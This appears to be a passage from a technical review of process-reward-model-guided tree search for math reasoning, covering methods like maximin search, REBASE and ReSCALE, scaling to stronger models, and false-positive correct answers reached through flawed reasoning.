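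*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* uses maximin search, a more cautious method that favours paths that remain competitive even if the scores are somewhat wrong. If the plausible error in the example is one standard deviation, the wrong step could be worth as little as 0.67 and the correct one as little as 0.73, so a cautious search would choose the correct step. Without extra training, maximin search improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

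A highly uncertain score may be too high or too low, so treating it as too high can lead a search to discard a correct step. Song and colleagues give an example of a correct step with unusual wording that received a low, uncertain score. A search that assumes the worst would discard this step, while one that rescores promising but uncertain steps might keep it.

The uncertainty estimates can be wrong too. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, also from 2026, trained a separate model to predict when a PRM's scores are unreliable and gave uncertain steps more continuations. The model predicted well on new examples similar to its training data, but its predictions didn't improve the search. With instruction-tuned language models, the method only matched beam search. With models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, results got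 consistently worse as the budget grew. Both the PRM and the model meant to catch its mistakes become less reliable as the search moves into unfamiliar reasoning.

### Relying on the scorer less

A search can also limit the damage from a bad score without knowing which scores are bad. Yu and colleagues ran preliminary tests of two simple changes. One selects candidates at random, favoring high scores, instead of always keeping the top few. The other completes each candidate once before judging it, much as Monte Carlo tree search does.

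*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) introduced REBASE, which gives each unfinished solution a share of the next continuations according to its PRM score. A slightly underrated path gets fewer continuations but usually isn't eliminated. Song and colleagues use the same rule in their method, but in their MATH experiments REBASE alone averaged 65.7%, only about a point better than beam search, so sharing continuations among paths isn't enough.

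Another option is to use the scorer less often than at every step. In the earlier example, ten selections with a 3% risk each lose 26% of the problems. Three would lose only 9%, provided that judging longer passages is no riskier. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity* (2025) lets the search adjust the number of steps between selections. This gave up to 3.1% higher accuracy than beam search and 3.6% higher than best-of-N, while using over 52% less computation.

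### A different selection rule

Some failures come from how the planner distributes its simulations. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B and a value network trained on the outcomes of sampled solutions. Accuracy fell at the largest search budget on both GSM8K and Game24, a task of making 24 from four numbers.

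In searches that ended in wrong answers, a few actions had received most of the visits. Larger search budgets made the imbalance worse, and the planner favoured the most visited action even if a rarely visited one was better.

The ReSCALE method replaces PUCT at the root with Sequential Halving. For example, Sequential Halving takes three rounds with eight candidate steps and 24 simulations.

1. It gives each of the eight steps one simulation and drops the worst four.
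2. It gives each of the remaining four steps two simulations and drops two.
3. It gives each of the last two steps four simulations and chooses the better one.

Each round gives all the remaining steps the same number of simulations, so no step can receive most of the simulations early. ReSCALE also adds random "Gumbel" noise to the language model's preferences to vary which steps it considers first. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

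| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

Both methods used the same language model and value network, so the selection rule must have caused much of the decline. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered this by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

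On GSM8K, ReSCALE's best average is still only 2.4 points above that of the AlphaZero-style search with a small budget, and it needs at least eight times as much generated text to reach it. ReSCALE also still depends on the value network. Under its scoring formula, a step whose estimated value is 0.1 higher after four visits can outrank one that the language model rates more than 200 times as likely. If the network overrates a step and everything that follows from it, that step will survive every round.

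### Stronger language models

The main studies used language models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026. There is some evidence that step scores help less as the language model improves. In experiments by Dalal and colleagues, the PRM raised accuracy by 8.9 points for the weakest model and by 3.4 points for the strongest. The results of Song and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table gives accuracy on MATH, averaged over their budgets and over the two newer of their three PRMs.

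| Language model | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8% | 83.1% |

Beam search helped the two weakest models by 5 to 6 points and slightly hurt the strongest. This is partly because strong models have less room for improvement. A PRM can also catch the more obvious mistakes that weak models make, but a strong model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to recognise. With Math-Shepherd, the oldest of the three PRMs, beam search did worse than best-of-N for four of the five models.

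The negative result in *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* fits this pattern. The method worsened results for models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, as modern reasoning models are. A better scorer could still help stronger models. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, still lists reward quality as one of the two main obstacles to tree search, along with the amount of computation required, and describes a persistent gap between learned PRMs and perfect verifiers.

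### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Nearly all these experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. But a model can reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, so the answer check is itself a substitute for the objective.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step. The study tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but none of the newer models that write very long chains of reasoning. Some solutions with correct answers skipped essential calculations, and others contained errors that didn't change the answer. In one, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification. In another, it calculated $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$ as about 3.318, when the sum is about 3.847.

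These false positives occurred with best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, and more computation did not eliminate them. They were more common on harder problems and in general-purpose models than in models specialised for mathematics. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than a general-purpose model with 70 billion. Language models, including GPT-4o, were also poor at spotting the flaws, so using one to check the reasoning would not have solved the problem.

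Lucky answers inflate coverage most, because one is enough for a problem to count as solved. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the large gap between coverage and best-of-N shrank when they counted only solutions with sound reasoning. Lucky answers may therefore explain part of repeated sampling's lead over beam search, although they are unlikely to explain all of a 30-point lead on MATH.

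False positives can also affect the scorers. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels depend on whether continuations reach the right answer, so a flawed step gets credit whenever the language model recovers from it. Developers also often train language models on the models' own solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. Wang and colleagues warn that this can teach a model answers without teaching it how to solve the problems. A formal proof checker would reject the flawed steps, but someone must first translate the problem into a formal language.
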